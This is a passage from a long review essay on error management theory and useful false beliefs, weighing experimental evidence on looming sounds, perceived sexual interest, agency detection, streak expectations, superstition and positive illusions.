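People moved the threshold a third of the way, which got them more than half of the available gain in points with almost no loss of accuracy. Moving it all the way would have earned them another 0.04 points each time, but with more wrong answers. Someone who takes even a little satisfaction in a correct answer might reasonably stop early. But people also might not have noticed they were missing so few points, especially as they didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right.

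*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) provides stronger evidence that people want to be right. People had to say whether they had seen items before, when they had little or no memory to rely on and one kind of error had serious consequences. They could have avoided that error by nearly always giving the safe answer. Instead, they made it at least 25% of the time on average, even when they received a reprimand each time. Making them lose their own money was no more effective than the reprimands. In the final experiment there was nothing to remember, and most people still relied partly on information that they knew was useless.

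False feedback can move thresholds, as money can. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. People miss more targets when targets are rare; in earlier research, lowering the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Kunar and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than those given no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with cancer from those without did not change significantly, so they had mainly lowered their threshold for reporting one.

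The result also shows that McKay and Efferson's three routes are hard to separate. Hearing that you have missed many cancers could make you care more about missing the next one. It could also make you think that cancers are more common than you had assumed, a reasonable inference from the false feedback. Either change would lower the threshold, and the error counts would look the same.

In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) measured how long a line looked to people separately from what they decided about it. The 138 participants saw a line for half a second, then either said whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line or reproduced its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had gone. Each participant was in one of three groups. In the first, wrongly answering "long"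 was penalised more than wrongly answering "short", or the reverse. In the second, long or short lines were more common. The third saw lines with arrowheads that make them look longer or shorter than they are (the Müller-Lyer illusion).

| What pushed people towards one answer | Effect on "long or short" decisions | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| Unequal frequencies | 0.79 | 0.15 |
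| Arrowhead illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |

The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. Unequal penalties had the largest effect on decisions and almost none on the lengths people drew, so people answered "long" more often without seeing the lines as longer. The central objection would predict this result, but the lines were easy to see, and the result might not hold for a faint sound or a shape in the dark. An hour of artificial penalties also can't show how real penalties affected perception over millions of years.

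These experiments give the constraint argument some support. If people respond readily to probabilities but are reluctant to move their thresholds far enough when the costs are unequal, then exaggerating the probability of a serious danger could make up the difference, just as the farmer's false belief helped the animals. But the stakes in these tasks were small, and people may well not be equally reluctant when their lives are at risk. Whether people actually exaggerate the probability of serious dangers is a separate question.

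### Do people think worse outcomes are more likely?

Everyday observation can't settle this, because very bad events differ from mild ones in other ways. For example, radiographers overestimate the chance that a growth is malignant, but malignant tumours are rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare things whether or not they are harmful. News coverage also makes some disasters seem more common than they are.

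Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided these problems by showing everyone the same evidence. In an experiment that *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) describes in detail, people saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells representing an orchard, too many to count in the time allowed. Yellow cells were trees with bad apples. One group read that these apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there, while the other read that they were only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

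People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous, whether yellow cells made up less than 5% of the grid, half of it or more than 90%. The effect was moderate among the 73 people analysed, with severity accounting for about 9% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain. Two further experiments replicated the effect, but two with a different story did not. Harris concluded from later experiments that severity raised the estimates only when the story suggested somebody could still influence the outcome.

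This condition suggests that people were adjusting what they said. A farmer who hears too low a number might leave the poisonous trees standing, while one who hears too high a number would only take unnecessary care. Giving an estimate is therefore an action in which one error can do more harm than the other. Suppose someone looks at the grid and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the best answer is 50%. If each point of underestimation is four times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best answer is 56%, because the true figure then has an 80% chance of being lower. The person can say 56% without believing that poisonous apples are more common than sour ones would be.

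If nobody can do anything about the outcome, an underestimate does no special harm, so there is no reason to adjust the answer. Harris also found no effect of desirable outcomes in four other experiments, and considers this consistent with the same explanation. The explanation is good, but it doesn't rule out a real change in belief. Thinking about a poisoned child might make the yellow cells more noticeable, and the experiments recorded only the numbers people gave.

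Professionals make similar adjustments. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) reports that Southeast Asian weather forecasters rated events as more likely when their consequences were more severe. Severity also affected the probabilities they inferred from other people's warnings. The forecasters seemed unaware of doing this, which counts against deliberate exaggeration. But people can also set a threshold unconsciously, and the study wasn't designed mainly to test awareness. The paper concludes that unequal losses could explain the effect but that the psychological mechanism needs further testing.

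Adjusting a probability for the severity of the outcome can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10%, and staying at home through a flood is four times as bad as leaving needlessly. A household should then leave only if the chance is above 20%, so at 10% it should stay. If forecasters raise the stated chance to 25% because floods are so harmful, the household will leave. The harm has then been counted twice, once in the household's threshold and once in the forecast.

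## What tests of proposed false-positive biases have found

Researchers have proposed several error management biases. The best known are that people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do, that men overestimate women's sexual interest, that people detect agents who aren't there, and that they see streaks and causes in chance. People who show these biases may not hold false beliefs. They could believe accurately but act cautiously, like a forecaster who knowingly overstates the chance of a flood. To show that a belief is distorted, researchers have to rule this out. They also have to show that the bias exists because one kind of error does more harm than the other, since people can err on the safe side by accident.

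### Approaching sounds

A sound usually gets louder as its source comes closer. Haselton and Nettle argue that natural selection favoured a tendency to hear the source as arriving sooner than it does, because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. They assume this difference in harm rather than measure it, but it is hard to dispute that preparing too late is worse.

People tend to respond early to approaching vehicles. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* (Silva, Lamas and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1990 experiment in which Schiff and Oldak asked people to press a button when they thought an approaching vehicle would reach them. The vehicle disappeared before it arrived. People pressed too early, and earlier still when they had only heard the vehicle. In a 1993 experiment with recordings of a passing car, listeners expected it too early in 84% of trials.

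Neuhoff, Long and Worthington (2012), in *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds*, found that weaker and less fit listeners responded earliest to approaching sounds. That makes sense if people who need longer to get out of the way leave themselves more time. The Hearing Review reports that 98% of the listeners responded too soon, and Live Science's *Sounds Scare Scrawny People More Easily* gives the average lead as 130 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.7 metres in that time.

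An early press could still be a cautious action based on an accurate belief. Suppose a listener's best estimate of the arrival time is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds (about how much judgements varied in Silva and colleagues' experiment), and that pressing late is three times as bad as pressing early by the same amount. The listener should then press when there is a 25% chance that the sound has already arrived, which is about 0.13 seconds before the best estimate. That matches the average lead without any false belief. Pressing late had no bad consequences in the laboratory, but listeners might have kept a habit learned in traffic.

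Judgements of speed avoid this problem because the listener doesn't have to be ready for anything. In *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, Neuhoff (2016) played simulated moving sounds to 80 people online and asked how fast the source was going. On average, they said 39 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 32 for receding ones. In a second experiment, 200 people each heard sounds moving in only one direction, so they couldn't guess the hypothesis by comparing the two. Their average estimates were 36 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 28 for receding ones.

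But the true average speed was about 45 miles per hour, so listeners underestimated the speed of approaching sounds too. Someone who thinks a 45-mile-an-hour car is doing 39 has less time before it arrives than they believe. Neuhoff notes that people are generally poor at estimating speed in numbers, and analyses only the differences between conditions. This is reasonable, but the experiments therefore show that listeners judge approaching and receding sounds differently, not that they err on the side of safety.

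Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, tested for the error more directly. They played 30 students a tone that rose or fell in loudness by 15 decibels, followed by a steady tone, and asked whether the steady tone was as loud as the end of the first. If the students overestimated how loud the rising tones were at the end, they should have accepted steady tones that were slightly too loud more often than ones that were slightly too quiet. They did the opposite with the louder rising tones and showed almost no preference with the quieter ones.

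In a second experiment, 32 students also judged tones that didn't change, and tended to hear the loud ones as quieter than they were. Once Merz and colleagues allowed for this, the students judged rising tones accurately on average, but heard falling tones as ending louder than they did. The asymmetry therefore came from misjudging sounds that were moving away, where the mistake offers little protection. The students judged loudness rather than arrival time, so people might still misjudge when a sound will reach them.

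Ordinary properties of hearing may explain much of the asymmetry. In *A loudness model for time-varying sounds predicts asymmetries in estimates of loudness*, Kolarik, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) used a standard model in which perceived loudness lags behind the sound and catches up faster when the sound gets louder than when it gets quieter. Each millisecond, perceived loudness closes 4.5% of the remaining gap after a rise but only 3.3% after a fall, so 20 milliseconds after a sudden change it has closed 60% of the gap for a rise and 49% for a fall.

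Kolarik and colleagues asked ten blindfolded listeners how much the loudness of tones changed when their level rose or fell by 15 decibels. Listeners thought that the rising tones changed more, as Neuhoff first reported in 1998, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 or above with the average ratings. This is slightly weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because there were only eight averages to predict for each way of responding, and Kolarik and colleagues chose the moment at which listeners supposedly judged the starting loudness because it fitted the data best. The model also underestimates how much louder a rising tone seems overall.

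An explanation based on how hearing works doesn't exclude an evolutionary one, since selection could have produced the faster response to rising sounds. But the findings don't fit the evolutionary account very well. In another experiment from 2026, Kolarik and colleagues tested four of its predictions about distance. As predicted, listeners judged approaching sounds to be closer than receding ones, and the difference was greater for nearby sounds. Contrary to the other two predictions, the difference was no greater for tones than for noise, and listeners didn't think that approaching sounds had travelled farther.

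Neuhoff's original asymmetry appeared with tones but not with white noise, a steady hiss. Defenders of the evolutionary account explain this by saying that a tone is a better sign of a single moving object. That may be so, but a predator pushing through grass sounds more like a hiss than a tone. Silva and colleagues asked six listeners whether a hissing sound would pass them before or after a beep, and found no consistent bias, although the pooled judgements were about 3% early. They also silenced roughly the last tenth, third or half of the approach. A listener with less information should want a bigger safety margin, but the margin didn't grow.

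Other evidence is harder to explain by loudness. In a 2017 experiment that Kolarik and colleagues acknowledge, researchers made nearby sounds seem to approach by changing their mix of frequencies, with hardly any change in loudness, and still found a bias. *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* (2024) compares the brain responses of newborns and adults. Newborns responded more strongly to approaching sounds only when the loudness changed, while adults also did so when the frequencies changed, which suggests that part of the preference is inborn and part is learned. *Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* (2025) reports that approaching sounds involve frontal brain regions typically associated with threat. These results are good evidence that the brain gives approaching sounds priority, but a cautious listener with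 accurate beliefs about where the sounds are would do that too.

### Women's sexual interest

The assumed asymmetry is that an ancestral man who missed a willing partner lost a chance to have children, while one who approached an uninterested woman lost only some time and dignity. McKay and Efferson point out that pursuing uninterested women would probably have harmed him in other ways too. The size of the asymmetry is therefore a guess, and it presumably varied with how others punished unwelcome advances.

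In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey had pairs of students, a man and a woman who didn't know each other, talk for five minutes while another man and woman secretly watched. Both the men who talked and the men who watched rated the woman in the conversation as more seductive and promiscuous than the women did. But men also rated the man in the conversation in more sexual terms than women did. Abbey concluded that men generally see the social world in more sexual terms. A fear of missing a partner wouldn't explain why heterosexual men see more sexuality in other men.

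McKay and Efferson caution that the observers' disagreement about the same conversation doesn't necessarily mean that one sex was wrong. Men and women may have had different experiences before the experiment, and so may reasonably have started with different expectations about how interested a woman is likely to be. Someone who starts by putting the chance of interest at 20% and someone who starts at 40% can both update correctly on the same smile and still disagree. If different experience is the whole explanation, their beliefs should converge as they watch more of the same evidence, but a five-minute conversation can't test that. However, McKay and Efferson acknowledge that Haselton and Buss offered convincing evidence against a related explanation.

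In 2000, Haselton and Buss asked students what various courtship behaviours implied about a person's intentions. Men inferred more sexual intent from women's behaviour than women did, except when judging their own sisters. In 2003, Haselton surveyed about 200 students on how often someone of the opposite sex had misread their interest in real life. Women recalled more men who had overestimated their interest than underestimated it, while men reported no such imbalance. Bendixen repeated the survey in Norway in 2014 and found similar results for women.

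Such surveys can't easily distinguish beliefs from actions, because a man who asks a woman out despite knowing his chances are low looks just like one who overestimated them. The woman is also more likely to remember him than a man who knew his chances were low and said nothing.

Asking men what they believe avoids that difficulty, but researchers must then decide what counts as the truth. In 2012 Carin Perilloux, Judith Easton and David Buss had 199 students take part in three-minute conversations, then rate their own sexual interest in each partner and their partner's interest in them. On average, men's estimates of women's interest were higher than the women's own ratings, and women's estimates of men's interest were lower than the men's own ratings.

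Measuring men's errors against women's own reports assumes that those reports are accurate, which Perilloux and Robert Kurzban questioned in 2015. They found the usual gap between men's estimates and what women said about their own intentions. But when women estimated other women's intentions, their answers were close to the men's. Both sexes also thought that women tend to say they are less interested than they really are. If a woman's interest is 40 on a scale of 100 and she reports 30, a man who correctly estimates 40 will seem to have overestimated it by 10. People often judge women harshly for such interest, so women have reasons to understate it and may do so even on an anonymous form.

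Agreement between men and other women about a woman's intentions doesn't show that they are right either, because both could share the same stereotype. The woman presumably knows more about her intentions than anyone else does, even if she doesn't report them fully. Her later behaviour might serve as a third standard, but she may turn down someone she is interested in for many reasons. Without a better measure of women's intentions, researchers can show that men's estimates are higher than women's reports, but not whether the estimates are wrong or by how much.

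Even if men overestimate women's interest, unequal error costs may not be the reason. In a 2020 study of 1,226 speed-daters, Anthony Lee and colleagues found the usual pattern of men overestimating their partners' interest and women underestimating it. The difference between the sexes almost vanished once they took account of how open people were to casual sex and how far people assumed that their partners felt as they did. Suppose (with invented numbers) that men's interest averages 6 out of 10 and women's averages 4, and that everyone guesses halfway between their own interest and their partner's. Both sexes will then guess 5 on average, so men will overestimate and women will underestimate even though they follow the same rule. Projecting one's own feelings onto others would also explain why the bias disappears when men think about their sisters.

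Men may also be worse at reading the signals. In a 2008 study, Coreen Farris and colleagues showed students photographs of women. Men mistook friendliness for sexual interest more often than women did, but they also mistook sexual interest for friendliness more often. This pattern suggests that men had more trouble telling the two apart, not that they needed less evidence to infer sexual interest.

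Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, thinks people may inherit biases of perception, such as the one for approaching sounds, but learn biases of belief from experience and culture. Fox's main example is the companion claim that women underestimate men's willingness to commit. Neither women past menopause nor women especially interested in a committed relationship show this bias. Fox argues that women learn how much a pregnancy without support would harm them and adjust how much evidence of commitment they require. That is plausible, but an inherited bias could also switch off when pregnancy is no longer possible, so these exceptions don't show which explanation is right.

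### Agents that aren't there

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people see faces in clouds and persons behind events because it's safer to mistake a boulder for a bear than the reverse. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that the mind has a "hypersensitive agency detection device" that readily attributes noises and movements to something with intentions. On this view, religious belief partly grows out of false alarms. Someone hears a creak at night, senses a presence, finds nobody there and concludes it was a ghost or a god.

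The cost asymmetry is the same one that makes the walker step back from a rustle, and it is about as plausible as any in this field. But a walker who steps back usually looks again and sees that it was the wind. If false alarms are frequent and easily corrected, people should learn that the feeling of a presence is unreliable, as they do with an oversensitive smoke alarm. Something else has to explain why they would trust the feeling and keep a religious belief based on it.

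In a series of experiments published in 2019, David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested the more basic claim that people over-detect agents for safety's sake. If they do, they should over-detect most when they feel threatened. The researchers made volunteers feel threatened in several ways and asked them to look for an agent in ambiguous material, such as a cloud of moving dots that might contain a walking figure. Threat did not reliably lead people to detect more agents. The agent-related wording that Efferson, McKay and Fehr added to their guessing game had no detectable effect either.

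These failures count against the theory, but they aren't decisive. A frightening experience in a laboratory doesn't make it more likely that there is a person among the dots on a screen, and missing that person does no harm, so a well-designed detector would have no reason to change its threshold. Barrett's proposal had led people to expect that fear would affect unrelated judgements of agency, and no such effect was found in the experiments. They provide weaker evidence about someone who is alone in a forest at night, and no evidence about whether people's ordinary threshold is already low.

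In a preregistered 2019 study, Marc Andersen and colleagues had people walk through a virtual forest and report any beings they detected. People who expected a high chance of meeting a being made many more false detections than people who expected a low chance. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less.

Signal detection theory predicts that expectations will have a large effect on false alarms, even in someone who has perfectly good judgement and considers both errors equally bad. Suppose two people have equally weak evidence (d′ = 1), but one expects a being to be present 20% of the time and the other 80%. If each tries to make as few errors as possible given those expectations, the first should raise a false alarm on about 3% of the occasions when nothing is there, and the second on about 81%. This difference doesn't require a special mental mechanism for detecting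 agents.

Andersen and colleagues point out that this could reverse the direction of the theory. People who have learned from their community that spirits live in the forest will expect to meet them, and so will detect them more often. These detections may then strengthen a belief they already hold. Survey results fit this explanation better than they fit Barrett's. In 2013 Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan found that people's tendency to see human qualities in non-human things was related to paranormal beliefs but did not predict belief in God.

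People who see a face in a cloud rarely think that the cloud is a person, so they rarely hold a mistaken belief. Researchers have yet to show that people systematically overestimate how likely it is that an agent is present, relative to what their evidence and expectations support, let alone that the harm of missing an agent led them to do so.

### Streaks in chance

In a 2009 foraging game run by Wilke and Barrett (the anthropologist Clark Barrett, not the Barrett of the agency device), people guessed as if hits came in streaks, even though the computer was in effect tossing a coin. The players were American students and Shuar people, who hunt and grow crops in the Amazon region of Ecuador. Both groups expected streaks for every kind of resource, though the American students expected them less for coin tosses. McKay and Efferson add that people showed no sign of learning during the task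 and, if anything, expected streaks more as it went on.

Unlike the other three proposals, the expectation of streaks doesn't depend on one error being worse than the other. Haselton and colleagues classify it as a heuristic, not as error management. Fruit, game and water usually come in patches, so someone who has just found a berry will probably find another nearby. Assuming the world is patchy would have been a good starting point for our ancestors, and people who have never met a truly random sequence have little reason to drop that assumption. The two wrong guesses in the experiment were equally bad, so a reluctance to make one of them can't explain the result.

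Coin tosses can't show that expecting streaks makes people guess worse, because every way of guessing them does equally well, as McKay and Efferson argue. Researchers can test for this with a sequence that alternates more often than chance, since people who keep expecting streaks will usually be wrong.

In 2011, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Andreas Wilke and Peter Todd had people choose between two simulated slot machines and predict the next result. One machine was random, while the other produced either more streaks or more alternation than chance would, a pattern people could exploit. People were much better at exploiting streaks. When the pattern was alternation, they often kept choosing the random machine, even though it earned them less money. Tommy Blanchard, Wilke and Benjamin Hayden found something similar in 2014 with three rhesus monkeys, which gambled more successfully when wins were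 clumped than when they were spread out.

These are better tests of belief than most others in this field, because people who understood the alternating machine would have chosen it. They are still not conclusive, because someone might miss the alternation simply because it is harder to keep track of, without actively believing in streaks. People also sometimes make the opposite mistake. After a run of red at the roulette table, many gamblers think that black is due. Any general account has to explain when people expect a run to continue and when they expect it to end. One suggestion is that people expect streaks from skill and nature but reversals from machines they know to be random, though the Americans in Wilke and Barrett's experiment still expected some streaks from coins.

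Belief in the "hot hand", the most famous example of the bias, may not be an error. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that basketball players have no hot hand, since a player was no more likely to score after several hits than after several misses, and the belief became a textbook illusion. In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a subtle mistake in the method, which coin tosses can illustrate. Three tosses of a fair coin can produce six sequences in which at least one toss comes straight after a head. The shares of heads among those tosses, calculated separately for each sequence, are 0, 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, which average 5/12, or about 42%, rather than 50%.

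In short sequences, a player whose shooting was unaffected by earlier shots would on average appear to do worse after a hit. Players who did equally well after hits and misses were therefore doing better than chance after hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found evidence of a hot hand in the original data. Fans may still exaggerate the effect, but experts were probably wrong for more than thirty years to say that fans were imagining it.

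### Causes in chance

Unequal costs could more directly explain seeing a cause where there is none. In 2009, Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published a model of when natural selection favours acting as if one event causes another. In the model, an animal hears a rustle that a predator may follow. The animal does best by following the ordinary threshold rule, even if most of its responses are unnecessary.

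Foster and Kokko then show how an animal could come to respond to something that never signals danger. In the earlier waterhole example, fleeing needlessly loses one unit, and staying when the threat is real loses 20 units more than fleeing would. Suppose the animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, 10 of them caused by predators, and 100 rustles in the trees, none of them caused by predators.

| What the animal does | Units lost over 200 rustles |
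|---|---|
| Ignores every rustle | 200 |
| Flees from every rustle | 190 |
| Flees only from rustles in the grass | 90 |

An animal that can't tell the two sounds apart does slightly better by fleeing from both, which makes it look superstitious about trees. If there were 150 rustles in the trees, fleeing from everything would lose 240 units, and the animal should ignore every rustle. Learning to tell the sounds apart would save 100 units over the original 200 rustles, so it is worth doing if it takes less than half a unit of effort per rustle.

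The model explains why selection doesn't eliminate superstitious behaviour. It also predicts that mistaken responses will be most common when the real link between two events is weak to moderate, because responses to a strong link are usually correct and responses to a very weak one aren't worth making.

However, Foster and Kokko define superstition by what an animal does. An animal that flees from every rustle may correctly judge that a rustle it can't identify has a 5% chance of being a predator. Its belief would then match the Bayesian benchmark for its evidence, even though an observer with better hearing would know that rustles in the trees are harmless. The model therefore supports a biased choice but doesn't require a distorted belief. The model also isn't evidence about people. Someone who refuses to walk under ladders can usually tell a ladder from a real danger, so the refusal probably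 isn't explained by an inability to distinguish them.

Experiments on people have mostly tested what makes them see more patterns. One prominent answer is feeling a lack of control. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that people who felt this way saw more images in random dots and made more superstitious connections. In 2018 Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried to produce illusory patterns in the same way in a series of experiments, but couldn't.

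### How strong is the evidence?

Of the four proposed biases, the one about approaching sounds has the strongest evidence that people misjudge the world in the proposed direction. Many laboratories have found a difference between responses to approaching and receding sounds, using several kinds of judgement, and in monkeys as well as people. It is also the only one of the four in which people clearly tend to make the safer error, at least when they judge arrival times. But the 2026 experiments have weakened the case considerably, and another failure to find the error in approaching sounds themselves would be a good reason to rank this bias lower.

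The expectation of streaks ranks a close second. Its best experiments are better designed, because people lost money by holding on to the expectation and had no cautious reason to keep it. But there are fewer of these experiments, and the opposite mistake is too common for anyone to call expecting streaks the mind's general default yet. The expectation would rank first if the only question were which bias looks most like a distorted belief. Superstition ranks well below it, because Foster and Kokko offer a sound argument about behaviour but hardly any evidence about belief.

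Men's overestimation of women's sexual interest has the third-strongest evidence. The gap between men's estimates and women's reports is easy to reproduce, but it may partly reflect what women are willing to report, and men's projection of their own interest onto women explains much of the rest. Hypersensitive agency detection has the weakest evidence, because threat has not produced the predicted effect and people's expectations explain the clearest positive result.

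The order would be much less certain if it ranked these biases by the evidence that unequal costs produced them. Researchers have seldom varied the costs of the two errors while holding the evidence fixed. The expectation of streaks has some of the best evidence for a distorted belief, but it doesn't depend on unequal costs.

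## Whether a false belief can be useful in itself, and rational to hold

People who expect streaks in coin tosses may hold a false belief, but the belief itself may not help them. It could come with a useful habit of looking for patterns. To show that a false belief is useful in itself, a researcher has to show that people do better because they hold it, and even a useful false belief might not be rational to hold.

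### Breakdowns, by-products and adaptations

In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) sort false beliefs by how they arise. Some come from breakdowns, as in patients with a rare delusion who take their own reflection for a stranger. One such patient, F.E., had trouble perceiving faces, and another, T.H., could no longer make sense of mirrors. But many people have these problems without the delusion, so psychologists suspect that a second fault stops the deluded patients from rejecting the very unlikely idea that the reflection is someone else.

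Other false beliefs are tolerable by-products of a mind that is working properly. A careful reasoner can still believe a skilled liar. Casati and Bertamini (2010), in *False beliefs and naive beliefs*, give the example of everyday ideas about physics, which are partly wrong but rarely cause problems.

The third group, if it has any members, consists of adaptations: false beliefs that natural selection favoured because they helped the people who held them. McKay and Dennett set three demanding conditions. The benefit has to be systematic, which rules out a case where someone gets a flight time wrong, misses the flight and so avoids a fatal crash. The person has to believe the falsehood, not just act cautiously. And the belief itself has to produce the benefit, rather than being a side effect of a system that is beneficial overall. The false alarms of an oversensitive smoke detector are a side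 effect of this kind. The detector may be the best one on sale, but one that caught every fire without false alarms would be better.

A useful falsehood also has to keep working. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night, to give its owner more time in the morning. The trick stops working once the owner notices. Brains make similar corrections. People who put on lenses that distort or invert their view blunder about at first but move almost normally within days. A falsehood can therefore keep working only if the part of the mind that uses it can't check it or allow for it.

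### The candidates that fail

Most proposed error management biases fail McKay and Dennett's conditions because cautious action would explain them equally well. McKay and Dennett borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People look before they cross a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would probably bet that it wasn't. Since either mistake would be fatal, neither bet would be safer, and their choice would show what they believed.

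Delusions are more clearly beliefs, though some philosophers deny even that. A few delusions seem to protect the people who have them. After a car accident left a musician known as B.X. paralysed in all four limbs, his partner broke off all contact and began a new relationship, but B.X. became convinced that she was still faithful to him. His doctor thought the delusion protected him from overwhelming depression. McKay and Dennett compare this to a shear pin, a part of a boat's engine that breaks when the propeller hits a log and so saves more expensive parts. Perhaps something similar in the mind gives way under extreme stress and lets in comforting beliefs. But B.X. also had severe head injuries, which may have caused the delusion without any such protective mechanism. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a belief that makes someone feel better doesn't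 necessarily do that.

Dominic Johnson, Jesse Bering and others have argued that belief in punishing gods helped our ancestors by discouraging them from cheating when they wrongly thought nobody would find out. In one experiment, students cheated less after someone mentioned that a ghost had recently appeared in the testing room, but the experimenters didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts. In another, people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences with words such as "God" and "prophet". Words such as "civic" and "police" increased giving about as much, and a preregistered experiment in 2015 failed to replicate the effect of the religious words.

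Self-deception is another candidate for a useful false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes it as, at a minimum, seeming to acquire and keep a false belief against the evidence because of some motive or emotion. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people evolved to deceive themselves because liars who believe their own lies are harder to catch. But people who believe their own lie about where food is can't go and eat it. McKay and Dennett also knew of no direct evidence for the theory. In a preliminary study, McKay and others had strangers meet briefly and then play a game that rewarded trust. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on self-deception.

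Placebos come closer. People sometimes recover faster because they wrongly believe that a pill contains medicine. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the immune system saves its resources until there are signs of safety, such as the presence of a caregiver. In the past those signs were usually genuine. A sugar pill triggers the same response, much as saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar, so the benefit of the false belief is a by-product of a response to true ones.

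### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the false beliefs they consider, only positive illusions are useful in themselves. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about one's abilities, future or control over events. In their view, people evolved a tendency to believe certain flattering things whatever the evidence, and these beliefs are useful whether or not they are true. They don't suggest that selection favoured the beliefs because they were false.

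The best-known evidence is that most people rate themselves above average. In the 1970s, the College Board asked 828,516 American students taking its university entrance test to rate themselves. Kruger, Chan and Roese, who criticise the theory, report that 70% rated their leadership as above average and only 2% as below. A quarter put themselves in the top 1% for getting on with others.

These answers don't prove that anyone was wrong. The students knew the College Board would score their test, and students who take it may well be better leaders than those who don't. Most people can also be better than average if a few are very bad. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, note that a small number of drivers cause most accidents. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average.

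Kruger and colleagues accept that the effect survives such corrections. Their main objection is that people also have negative illusions. People overrate themselves at easy things, such as riding a bicycle, and underrate themselves at hard ones, such as telling a really good joke. Students thought they were more likely than others to live past 70, but less likely to live past 100. This suggests that people judge how well they will do and forget that others find the same things easy or hard. If people were simply biased to flatter themselves, we wouldn't expect them to underrate their chances of living past 100. But a self-flattering bias may still play some part. A 2020 meta-analysis of more than 950,000 people, by Ethan Zell and others, found that the tendency to rate oneself above average was robust, and stronger for personality traits than for abilities.

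McKay and Dennett suggest two ways such illusions could help. The first is by increasing effort. People who overestimate their abilities may attempt more and so achieve more. Illusions about other people could also increase effort. In one study 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour, and in another 86% of parents credited their child with more good qualities than the average child. Parents who thought more highly of their child were also more satisfied with parenthood, which might make them better at looking after their children. But parents may think well of a child because parenthood is going well, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

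The evidence from education is more direct, because researchers changed what students believed. Carol Dweck and colleagues taught some students that intelligence can grow with effort, and their grades improved more than those of students who got other help. The belief may or may not be true, and McKay and Dennett use it to show that a belief can raise effort either way. The benefit now looks smaller than it did when they wrote in 2009. In a national experiment that David Yeager and others published in 2019, a short lesson of this kind raised the grades of lower-achieving American students by about a tenth of a grade point.

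The second way is by improving health directly. McKay and Dennett rely most on a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, when the disease was nearly always fatal. Researchers measured how far the men realistically accepted their situation, partly by whether they agreed with the statement "I refuse to believe that this problem has happened". The men with the highest acceptance scores typically died nine months earlier than those with the lowest. The difference remained after allowing for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and self-reported health. In another study, healthy adults who thought unusually well of themselves had smaller heart and blood-pressure responses to stress, and recovered faster.

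It is hard to tell cause from effect in these studies. A man may accept his death because it is closer, with his body failing in ways that a count of symptoms doesn't capture. In *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, Wilson and Lynn cite larger studies that found no benefit. A nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer found that hopeful patients lived no longer than patients who were losing hope. A review of over 15,000 studies found that self-esteem had little connection with success in relationships, and no consistent connection with smoking, drinking or drug use. Wilson and Lynn also doubt that denial could help someone survive cancer if it stopped them from seeking treatment.

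McKay and Dennett reply that they never recommended unlimited self-esteem. They expect illusions to help only in moderation, because wildly overconfident people soon come to harm. That is a fair answer about self-esteem, but it does not address the cancer patients, whose hopes were exactly the kind supposed to prolong life.

Despite this, Wilson and Lynn think useful false beliefs are common. They argue that cultures teach children falsehoods, such as that enemies feel no compassion or that women are less intelligent than men, because these beliefs make people behave as the group requires. McKay and Dennett ask who benefits. Kings often gain when their subjects believe something false, but that doesn't make the belief good for the subjects. A belief might even benefit nobody and spread only because it is good at spreading. McKay and Dennett's question seems the right one to ask, and Wilson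 and Lynn's examples don't show who benefits.

### Common, useful, but not there for a purpose

In *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan objects that errors can be common and useful without being common because they are useful. A barnacle may wave its foot through the water 110 times before it catches anything. Failure is normal for barnacles, but they did not evolve to fail. Likewise, a mind that tries to judge distant or uncertain matters will often be wrong, and its mistakes will sometimes help.

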